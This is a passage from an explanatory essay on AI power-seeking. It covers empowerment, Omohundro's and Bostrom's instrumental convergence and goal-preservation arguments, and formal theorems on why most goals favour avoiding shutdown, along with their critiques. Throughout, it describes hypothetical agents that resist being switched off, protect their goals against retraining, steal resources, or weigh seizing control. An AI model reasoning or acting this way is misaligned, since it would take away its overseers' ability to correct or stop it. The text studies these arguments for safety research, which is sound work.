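Empowerment makes most sense for an agent that knows nothing about its future goals. Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals, each satisfied by a different outcome. An agent in a position to reach 13 of these outcomes has a 13% chance of being able to achieve its goal, compared with 6% in a position to reach only 6. In this case, Kreps's formula for the value of a menu ranks the two positions in the same order as empowerment. Alexander Turner's later definition of power also averages over possible goals.

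The two can rank options differently when there is risk. Suppose the agent must choose between being able to reach 13 outcomes for certain and an even chance of 5 or 30. The gamble gives it a 17.5% chance of being able to achieve its goal, compared with 13% for the certain option. But the gamble's average empowerment is 3.61 bits, less than the certain option's 3.70, so an agent that maximizes empowerment will refuse the gamble.

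Agents usually know more about their goals than empowerment takes into account. Hobbes defined power as the means to some apparent good, but empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, whether or not it is good for anyone. If a delivery robot's only customer lives in a corner, the robot will be less empowered at the customer's door than in an empty square. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent driven by empowerment will not seek out a goal in a position of low empowerment.

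Such an agent may also fail to use the options it has collected. Someone who cared only about having options would keep their savings forever unless spending them led to more options. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, compares empowerment with a newer proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for actually taking many different paths. An agent following this principle would spend the savings, but the principle doesn't distinguish good purchases from bad ones either.

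The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it looks one step ahead, the middle of a prison cell three squares wide scores as high as an open field. If it looks a hundred steps ahead in a small maze, it can reach every square from every other, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. Salge and his co-authors call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that no situation is better for them than another. The choice of sensors matters too, as the invisible box showed. Takahashi and Hayashi, who propose measuring empowerment per unit of energy in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), say that comparisons are meaningful only if researchers state their choice of horizon, noise and costs. These choices partly determine the goals of a machine that acts on the measure.

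Salge and his co-authors describe simulations in which several agents each tried to increase their own empowerment. In some, every agent ended up with a lot, but in others one agent could gain only if another lost. An agent with this motive would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, just as it had a reason to avoid the lava. Some researchers have instead designed machines to increase the empowerment of the people the machines serve.

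Empowerment has no level defined as enough. Suppose the delivery robot can make two moves within its horizon, and each upgrade doubles that number. In a large enough city, the number of cells it can reach rises from 13 to 41, 145 and 545, and its empowerment rises from 3.70 bits to 5.36, 7.18 and 9.09. Each upgrade adds between 1.6 and 2 bits, even if the robot never receives more than two parcels an hour from the depot. The gains would stop only when the robot could reach the whole city within its horizon, and even then a new sensor or tool might let it affect something else.

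Designers could make empowerment only a small part of the reward, but the result would depend on how heavily it was weighted, as it did for the robot that earned a bonus for each upgrade. Under the depot's limit, every upgrade after the first reduces the total by four parcels and adds nearly 2 bits of empowerment, so the robot would still upgrade all day if the reward valued one bit as much as three parcels.

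## The instrumental convergence thesis and goal preservation, from 2008

An agent may seek control even if nobody has rewarded it for doing so. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, however harmless their goals seemed. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In 2012, Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that very different agents will share some instrumental goals.

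### A robot that only wants to play chess

Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explained that the robot can't win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it. Money would buy chess books and tutors, and more computing power would help it find better moves, so it also has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. Nothing in its goal counts against doing so. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic of self-protection, although many adults still argued against it.

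The case for self-improvement is similar. Developing a better algorithm takes resources only once, and the robot benefits for as long as it exists. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by denying a machine access to its own code, because it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. He thought that making it feel sick at the idea of changing its code would fail too, since it could build another program to make the changes. But a machine that was equally averse to having another program make the changes would have no reason to build one.

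Omohundro also expected machines to remove inconsistencies in their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in a circle, paying for each trip, without ending up better off. Bostrom was more cautious about a similar argument for consistent beliefs. A clever bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent beliefs bets that together are sure to lose them money, but an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by being inconsistent.

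### From any final goal to the same instrumental goals

Bostrom combined the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines four challenges to this framework, including one from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If understanding those facts were enough to motivate anyone, a highly intelligent machine might be unable to care only about sand. Bostrom replied that he used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, which an agent could have without fully understanding moral facts.

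Bostrom listed five instrumental goals: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and gave the example that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them helps with many other goals.

An agent with a goal that concerns the future can often make success more likely if it still exists then, so it has a reason to preserve itself. This argument assumes that the agent's contribution will make a difference. A robot that wants parcels to arrive has little reason to survive if the depot has an equally good replacement, unless it wants to deliver them itself. Bostrom made a similar point about software agents, which may not need to preserve any particular copy of themselves. Omohundro thought that each copy would usually still protect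 itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

Cognitive enhancement improves an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its goals. An agent has reason to seek it only if poor decisions are part of what limits its success and the improvement justifies the resources it takes. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. But Bostrom thought enhancement would be enormously valuable to an agent with nearly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence, since it might then shape the whole future to its liking.

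Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs, but it also has drawbacks, including the effort of learning to use it. Its value depends on whose goals one considers. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but Bostrom thought the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good instrumental reasons to do so, because the looms made their skills obsolete.

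Resources are useful to an agent if it has the technology to turn them into something it wants and can get them without giving up too much. Competition can make them too hard to get, for instance if rivals have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom argued that even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent wants. Suppose a machine wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count. If there is a 1% chance of an undetected mistake, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining risk, the first check adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. The machine never has a reason to stop if checking has no downside, but it stops after two checks if it treats each one as equivalent to losing 0.05 points.

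### Three claims that are easy to merge

These arguments support the claim that certain things are useful for most goals. Two further claims are that a rational agent will pursue those things and that real systems will do so harmfully. Money is useful to almost everyone, for example, but many people turn down extra work, and most of those who want more money don't steal it. Bostrom words the thesis so that usefulness implies likely pursuit, though he adds that particular actions may still be hard to predict.

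Even the first claim needs a standard of comparison. On the delivery robot's three-hour shift, installing the upgrade leads to more deliveries than standing idle but fewer than starting work at once, so whether it helps depends on which alternative it is compared with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that two existing accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, don't provide what the argument needs.

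Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, set out what else must be true before an AI system will seek power in unintended and problematic ways. The system must be able to compare plans and choose between them, and this planning must drive its behaviour. It must be coherent enough to carry a plan through, and it must consider plans that involve seizing power. As for its goals, it must care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if they would be useful.

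The goal must also extend beyond a narrow setting. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that the chess program AlphaZero's only goal is to arrange pieces on a digital board, so improving its play would never give it a desire to do anything elsewhere. Omohundro's robot has a much broader goal, which is to win as many games as possible. The paper concludes that a specialized machine can't spontaneously acquire broad goals, and that designers are unlikely to create a machine with such goals by mistake. But the commercial agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed already accept objectives such as "make money", which could justify action almost anywhere.

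Carlsmith's last condition is that seeking power must be the system's best option overall. He compares it to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. Her choice depends on how satisfied she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed, and how bad it would be to get caught.

Suppose a delivery robot can make 10 deliveries by working normally, or spend two hours stealing parts from another robot for an upgrade. If it succeeds, it makes 16 deliveries, and if the depot catches it, it makes none. Stealing is better if the chance of success is above 10/16, or 62.5%. The required chance is higher if the robot dislikes stealing or would lose more by getting caught, even though the upgrade is equally useful. If it dislikes stealing as much as losing four deliveries, the chance must be above 87.5%.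 If it dislikes stealing as much as losing six, even certain success doesn't make stealing better. If it doesn't mind stealing but would also lose 50 deliveries the following week by getting caught, the chance must be above about 91%.

Carlsmith thinks that developers will probably build systems that meet, or nearly meet, the conditions on planning and goals, because companies want AI workers that can complete long, complicated projects. He is much less sure that seizing power will be such a system's best option. He thinks earlier writers often took this for granted because they imagined a machine that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a machine would run little risk of failing and could probably find a method it didn't object to, so even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to make it try. A weaker system has more to lose by trying, so developers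 can influence its choice by changing either its goals or its options.

Omohundro accepted that designers could prevent much of the harm. He recommended giving machines cooperative goals, and creating and enforcing laws to govern them. He compared his chess robot to a human sociopath, and his account of its crimes depends on the robot having no goals besides chess.

### Wanting to keep one's present goals

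Goal preservation differs from the rest of Bostrom's list because it concerns what an agent wants its own future desires to be. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them, which is the same reason the delivery robot had when it foresaw its desire to deliver parcels fading. Omohundro's robot would likewise resist being made to care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

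The argument assumes that the agent can foresee the change, that its future actions matter to its present goals, and that it judges the future by those goals. It applies only to final goals, because an agent will routinely drop instrumental goals that no longer help. Bostrom thought that for software agents goal preservation was in a sense more basic than survival, because a machine could let a successor replace it without loss if the successor had the same final goals and was at least as capable.

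How much an agent resists new instructions therefore depends on its final goal. If a robot's final goal is to deliver parcels, moving it to litter collection threatens that goal. But if its final goal is to do whatever the depot asks, delivering parcels was only a means to that goal, and it has no reason to resist the move. It would still have a reason to resist a change that made it stop caring what the depot asked.

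Omohundro and Bostrom both described exceptions to goal preservation, several of which arise when an agent deals with others. Omohundro suggested that a machine might accept new goals if the alternative was worse, as when a criminal agrees to be rehabilitated to stay out of prison. Suppose the depot will scrap the delivery robot with probability q unless it accepts a new goal that splits its time between parcels and litter. The robot would deliver 6 parcels with the new goal, or 10 with the old one if it refused and survived. Refusing leads to 10(1 − q) parcels on average, so the robot should accept if q is above 0.4, even judged by its old goal.

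An agent might also change its goals to make a threat or a promise credible. In the narrow lane, a robot's strong dislike of reversing would be as effective as having no reverse gear, if other robots could inspect its program. But the dislike has to be real, so it may also stop the robot from backing out of a dead end.

An agent may do better to delete part of a goal if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision.

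People seem less protective of their goals. Bostrom gave the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake. He suggested that such a person might already have a final goal of becoming someone who cares in this way, or of having experiences that involve the change. In either case, apparently giving up one goal may serve another that the person already has.

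J. Dmitri Gallow's later work, *Instrumental Divergence*, also found a tendency towards preserving desires, even among agents whose desires are selected at random.

### The timing problem

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that abandons its goal need not be irrational. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality, so they ask whether abandoning a goal is ever irrational in that sense.

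Suppose the delivery robot wants to deliver ten parcels on Tuesday, but deletes that goal on Monday night, before it is time to deliver anything. The parcels stay at the depot on Tuesday, but the robot no longer wants to deliver them, so it never fails at something it is still trying to achieve. Southan and his co-authors accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. They claim only that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

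The natural reply is that the robot makes its mistake on Monday, when it still wants the parcels delivered on Tuesday and knows they won't be if it deletes the goal. Selling its wheels that day would clearly be irrational, and deleting the goal is just as bad for the parcels.

The three authors answer that a goal is different from other means. Without wheels, the robot would fail on Tuesday at something it still wanted to do, but if it deleted the goal, it would no longer have that goal when it failed.

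This answer is hard to accept, because it makes irrationality depend on which goals the agent has when the failure happens. Someone who wants their savings to go to their sister when they die might burn the only copy of their will, knowing that the money will then go to somebody else. They will be dead and have no goals when the money is passed on, but burning the will is surely irrational, because they are deliberately destroying the means to a goal they have. The robot does much the same on Monday, unless there is some further reason to treat a goal differently from a will.

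The absence of a single moment of failure may not prove much, either. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a person who wants to write a book may have a good excuse each day for not writing, and so never write it. This case is only partly comparable to the robot's, since the person keeps the goal throughout.

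How a machine evaluates its plans matters more for predicting what it will do than whether dropping a goal breaks a rule. Suppose the robot can either keep its goal of delivering parcels or replace it with a goal of counting parked cars. It would deliver 10 parcels if it kept its goal, or count 100 cars if it switched. Each success is worth 1 point to a robot with the matching goal. On Monday, the robot could compare these plans in at least three ways.

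| Plan | Points by Monday's goal | Points by the goal it has on Tuesday | Failures at a goal it still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep delivering parcels | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Switch to counting cars | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A robot that judges the switch by Monday's goal will protect that goal. One that judges it by whatever goal it will have on Tuesday will switch, and would do even better to choose a goal that was already satisfied. One that cares only about avoiding failures at a goal it still has will be indifferent. Omohundro and Bostrom had the first kind of agent in mind, which includes a planner that scores every future state by a single fixed reward. Such a planner will reject the switch if it foresees the result, whether or not rationality requires it to. If it planned only as far as Monday night, it would not have this reason to reject the switch.

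The timing problem challenges the claim that every rational agent must tend to preserve its goals, but it gives little assurance about a machine built to plan for its present goals. Southan has said that the paper has a narrow target and that there could be other reasons to expect goal preservation. For instance, he found it plausible that developers will build systems that protect their own preferences, since people and current AI systems roughly do this.

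### Features to manage or failures to remove

Removing a machine's instrumental goals may be the wrong aim if they follow from the goals people give it. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains instrumental goals using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, or what must be the case if a certain end is to be achieved. People need bricks and beams only for some end, such as building a house. People impose ends on AI systems through design, training and use. Given such an end, enough time and particular surroundings, a system may need things that nobody told it to seek.

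Fourie thinks that other instrumental behaviour arises by accident, when separate causes combine in ways no designer foresaw. Aristotle gives the comparable case of a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. Fourie concludes that developers can't remove instrumental goals the way they would fix a software bug, and should instead shape a system's ends, constraints and surroundings so that whatever it does to achieve its ends remains acceptable. He suggests, for example, shortening the period over which systems plan.

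Hypothetical necessity fits some instrumental goals better than others. A delivery robot must charge its battery to deliver anything, and a robot with no instrumental goals would be useless. But it doesn't need the upgrade, which only lets it deliver more, nor does an agent need most of the money and control it might seek. Even what an agent really needs depends on its end, the time available and its surroundings, so changing these can sometimes remove an instrumental goal. The robot has no reason to install the upgrade on a three-hour shift, and it would have no reason to steal spare parts if they were free.

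Shortening the period over which a system plans also makes it less useful for some jobs. Carlsmith thinks that many tasks need only short-term planning, but that others, such as helping a company grow over five years, require planning further ahead.

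## Power-seeking theorems, 2016 to 2023, and their limits

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in words and examples. Between 2016 and 2023, several researchers proved mathematical versions of parts of it, with exact conditions under which an agent will gather resources, keep its options open or avoid being shut down. It is hard to know whether real machines meet those conditions.

### An agent that divides resources among regions

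*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe split into regions. At each step, an agent assigns some of its resources to each region and takes an action there. The action may change the region, use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be anything that makes more actions available, including technology. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total value.

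A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that gives back whatever the agent puts in and yields something extra, as a solar panel eventually produces more energy than was used to make it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan takes resources from a region if the agent doesn't care what happens there and resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

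For example, the delivery robot might make 10 deliveries with the parts it has, or 16 if it also takes the metal railings from a park. If it is indifferent to the park, it takes them. It also takes them if the difference between the best and worst states of the park is worth 4 deliveries to it, because the railings allow 6 more deliveries. If the difference is worth 8, the theorem doesn't apply, and the robot leaves the railings alone if taking them would be as bad to it as losing 8 deliveries.

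An agent that cares about a region may still change it. In the paper's main example, each region is a row of ones and zeros, and the agent wants as many ones as possible, with more weight on some regions than on others. It can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a zero into a one. If people live in a region with no weight, and there are enough zeros elsewhere, the agent destroys all or all but one of that region's digits. If the region has some weight, the agent still leaves at most one zero there, and every other digit ends up either a one or destroyed, which may not be what the people living there wanted.

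In this model, an agent trades with people only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking. Plentiful energy in space gives it no reason to spare the Earth's, since it can use both. The model therefore counts against some writers' earlier suggestions that a powerful machine would trade with people, or ignore them because resources are plentiful in space.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results unsurprising and compares them to his grinding coffee beans every morning because he cares little about the beans. He adds that designers choose the weights and could give the human region a large one, so that the agent would move resources towards people. That would stop the agent from stripping the region, but it would protect people only if the agent also valued what they value.

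Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected their theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. They acknowledged that their agent always finds the best plan and is not part of the world it acts on, so the model has no natural way to represent self-preservation or self-improvement.

### Power as an average over goals

That model starts from what an agent values. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked instead what would be best for most of the goals an agent might have. They defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

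POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ, R) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's present state and γ is its discount factor. The reward function R assigns a reward to every state, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. V(s, γ, R) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could get from s onwards under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. A reward of 1 at every later step would add up to γ + γ² + …, or γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

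Suppose the reward for each state is an independent draw, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A robot locked in a storage bay stays there forever, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. A robot at a junction can go to a parcel post, a litter post or a patrol post and stay there. It would choose the post with the highest reward, and the highest of three draws averages 3/4, so its POWER is 3/4. Unlike empowerment, POWER depends on how much the agent could gain from its options as well as on how many it has.

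The formula assumes that the agent knows how to get the best result. But it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery just because anyone could pick the winning numbers. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a second version, based on what the agent knows how to do, in which an agent can gain power just by learning. Suppose an environment has five possible final states. An agent that has no idea where its actions lead scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

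### Swapping rewards between states

Suppose the robot must choose between the bay and the junction, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. If the rewards of the four possible final states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four lie beyond the junction, so going to the junction is best with probability 3/4. With n posts beyond the junction, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 posts.

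This probability equals the junction's POWER only because the rewards lie between 0 and 1. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the POWER would be 7.5 and the probability would still be 3/4. The probability does depend on how far ahead the robot looks. If it cared only about its next step, it would compare the reward for the bay with the reward for standing at the junction, and each would be higher half the time.

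Turner and colleagues didn't want to rely on independent draws, so they considered what happens when two states swap rewards. The first row below is a reward function that makes the bay the best choice. In each of the other rows, the bay has swapped rewards with one of the posts.

| Bay | Parcels | Litter | Patrol | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Bay |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Junction |
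| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Junction |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | Junction |

Every reward function that favours the bay has three such partners that favour the junction. No two functions share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original. These four rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, of which 6 favour the bay and 18 favour the junction. Any four different numbers would give the same counts.

The 2021 version of the theorems used a weaker meaning of "most", under which at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with more options as favour the other. One theorem covers every discount factor but requires the larger part of the environment to contain a step-for-step copy of the smaller part. Another, for agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, is easier to apply because it compares only the places where they could end up.

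An action that leads to more POWER isn't always better for most goals. Suppose a very patient robot stands outside three rooms, A, B and C. It can enter A or B first. It can then move from A to B and from B to C, but it can't go back, and it can stay in any room indefinitely. With the same random rewards as before, A has a POWER of 3/4, because all three rooms are still available, and B has a POWER of 2/3. But the robot should enter A only if A is the best of the three rooms, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise it should go straight to B, because entering A first would delay reaching the best room.

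### Why most goals favour avoiding shutdown

In these models, shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, like the storage bay. If an agent maximizes average reward and could end up in at least two other places, most reward functions make it best to end up in one of those, and therefore never to enter shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost kills the player. Death leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of others possible. Under most reward functions, it is therefore best to avoid the ghost, even though most of these functions are unlike the game's own scoring.

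They concluded that switching off a misbehaving agent might not work, because the agent would generally prevent it if it could. They also conjectured that optimal agents that discount the future only slightly would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Agents that don't find the best action

Real agents seldom act optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the counting argument also applies to agents that don't. In their model, a decision-maker is anything that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each outcome. Suppose that for every setting that leads it to choose the bay, n rearrangements of that setting lead it to choose one of the posts, and no rearrangement is counted twice. The decision-maker is then "retargetable", and at least n times as many settings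 favour the posts as favour the bay.

A robot that always chose the worst outcome would qualify, because the lowest reward is on one of the posts in 18 of the 24 arrangements. A robot that chose a final state at random would also qualify. A robot that always went to the bay, regardless of its reward function, would not qualify.

Skill matters because rewards can't steer an agent towards something it can't reach. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, didn't explore well enough to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for items would have made it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, can find far more of the temple, so changing the rewards can send it to many more places. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable training methods to produce agents with a stronger tendency to seek power, though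 they describe the step from their theorem to advanced trained agents as speculation.

It also matters whether rewards attach to moves or to where the player ends up. Suppose the player has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards attach to moves, four fifths of the possible arrangements of rewards favour one of the other moves, and the player dies. If rewards attach to where the player ends up, most arrangements favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent rewarded for its moves less worrying, but also less useful.

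### Agents shaped by training

The goals an agent learns also depend on its training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore counted only "training-compatible" goals, which are those that fit what the agent did in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level, so its behaviour fits both getting the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, an example of goal misgeneralisation.

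Suppose a trained agent is in an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on. It has never visited any of the states it can reach from there, so their rewards made no difference in training. Swapping those rewards therefore turns one training-compatible goal into another. If the agent could return again and again to n of those states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, the share is at least 3/4.

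The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal, and every training-compatible goal is equally likely to be the one it learns.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative, and the agent discounts the future only a little.
- From the new situation, the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.

The third assumption is needed because the agent in this model receives the reward for shutdown only once, but can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. If rewards could be negative, the agent might prefer shutdown to avoid further losses.

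The assumption of equally likely goals is harder to accept, and CoinRun gives a reason to doubt it. When the coin moved, the agent kept doing what had worked before rather than pursuing an arbitrary goal. Similarly, a robot that had often obeyed an instruction to stop might obey it in a new building. The theorem requires the shutdown state to be new too, so it doesn't cover a robot that has already visited that state in training.

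### Learned goals are not random draws

Turner and colleagues warned in the original paper that designers don't choose reward functions at random. Their counts give every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, although some are much more likely to occur than others, and designers usually try to specify a good one. Turner and Tadepalli added that a reward function may be a poor description of what a trained agent wants. Rewards change the network during training, but they don't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

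Suppose designers want the robot to go to the bay at closing time and succeed 95% of the time. Otherwise, the robot ends up with a random arrangement of the four rewards. The chance that it avoids the bay is then 0.05 × 0.75, or just under 4%. The count of arrangements is the same as before, but we can now infer very little from it about what the robot will do. How often designers succeed depends on their training methods and can't be worked out by counting arrangements.

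The theorems also do little to explain how confident Turner was about the danger. In the introduction to his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he estimated a roughly 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. Less than two years later, he published an essay called *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) ("x-risk" means existential risk).

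In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad develops the point about random draws into a more general objection. He imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. There are again four outcomes, so 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange this person's values favour a crime. This count gives us no reason to expect a crime, because the person acts on the values they have and could not easily have had the others. The same might be true of an agent that learned its values from reasonably good training.

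Krakovna and Kramar answer part of this objection by ruling out goals that don't fit the training. But they treat the remaining goals as equally likely, so the objection still applies to every situation that training didn't cover. It applies in full to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which counts settings regardless of how likely each one is.

### Does shutdown count as one state?

Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move around inside. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three posts outside, the highest reward is in Dreamland for 97% of the ways to arrange the rewards. By the logic of the theorems, most goals would then lead the agent to enter.

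Either this is correct and the danger is easy to remedy, or a sophisticated agent would treat the 97 states as much the same and see no more reason to enter Dreamland than to shut down. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second view, but it implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

A defender could reply that most goals worth giving a machine concern the outside world. For a goal about parcels, it makes no difference whether the agent counts one sheep or fifty. Dreamland is therefore equivalent to shutdown for such goals, while the posts outside differ in ways that matter. This reply seems right, and it supports the original conclusion for agents with those goals. But it relies on an assumption about which goals machines will have, and the theorems were supposed to hold without one. The later theorems have the same problem because they also depend on how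 someone divides the possible outcomes into states.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity needs a stronger premise than any of these theorems provides. Thorstad calls this premise "catastrophic goal pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue some goals so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He points out that most people want money, but almost nobody seeks control of the world. Similarly, an agent can want to keep its own options open without wanting to take away everyone else's. Thorstad also cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

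POWER is also much broader than power over people. An agent has more of it whenever it is better able to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save whales. None of the later theorems connects POWER to power over people. Turner and Tadepalli generalize the tendency to keep options open, and Krakovna and Kramar prove a result about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown still matters even if no catastrophe follows, because a depot owner who can't switch off a robot has lost control of it, whether or not the robot wants anything more.

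In his 2024 paper, Thorstad also objected that the agents in the models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider reasons against doing so. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem partly answers this objection, because it applies to any decision-making method that can be retargeted, however sophisticated. But a machine that refused to harm people whatever its other settings could not be retargeted towards harming them, and the theorem gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible or unlikely.

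The stronger premise also has an informal argument behind it, which starts from the likelihood that developers will release misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals people wouldn't want them to have. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but argues that its degree matters. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten anyone. To be a threat, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or value something else enough to outweigh that concern.

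Thorstad finds the usual evidence too weak to establish misalignment of that degree. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests. These were very simple systems, and he expects broadly trained systems to make fewer such mistakes. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, citing the harm.

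That answer is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of how a model would act over a long task. Turner similarly wrote in his dissertation that an AI system might know what people wanted and still not do it. Thorstad allows that someone could argue that machines will understand moral reasons without acting on them, but he insists that the claim needs an argument. He is right that neither the theorems nor the tomato example establishes it, though one refusal in a conversation doesn't establish that machines will act on the moral reasons they understand.

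Thorstad concludes that the case for dangerous power-seeking needs more specific assumptions about how machines learn and what they want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Gallow and Tarsney, 2025) examines how much we can predict without those assumptions.

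## How training can turn a means into an end

Money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people want it for itself. John Stuart Mill observed in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), that people often want to possess money more than they want to use it, and that this desire can keep growing while their desires for what it can buy are fading. He thought the same happened with power and fame, which also give some immediate pleasure.

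Mill believed that people ultimately desire only happiness, so he concluded that money had become part of some people's happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore called this a plain contradiction, since Mill had argued that pleasure is the only thing anyone desires. Moore's objection counts against Mill's theory of what is good, but not against Mill's observation that some people come to want money for its own sake.

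In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport built a theory of motivation on similar cases. He called a motive "functionally autonomous" if it grew out of an earlier motive but no longer depends on it. For example, someone might become a sailor to earn a living and still long for the sea years later, as a wealthy banker.

The agents in Omohundro and Bostrom's arguments seek power only as long as it helps them achieve something else. An agent that had come to want power for its own sake would keep seeking it even when it served no other goal.

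### How reward spreads back to the means

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate the value of each state from experience. After each step, they move the estimate for the state they were in towards the reward they received plus the estimate for the state they reached. This gradually passes value back from a reward to the states that led to it.

Suppose a delivery robot picks up a key, takes it to a locker, and earns a reward of 1 for the parcel inside. Its estimates of future reward all start at 0 and move halfway to their targets on each run, with no discounting. After the first run, only the estimate for being at the locker with the key has risen, to 0.5. On the second run, the estimate for having picked up the key moves halfway to that 0.5, reaching 0.25. It rises to 0.5 on the third run and about 0.69 on the fourth, and continues towards 1. Picking up the key never earns a reward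 itself.

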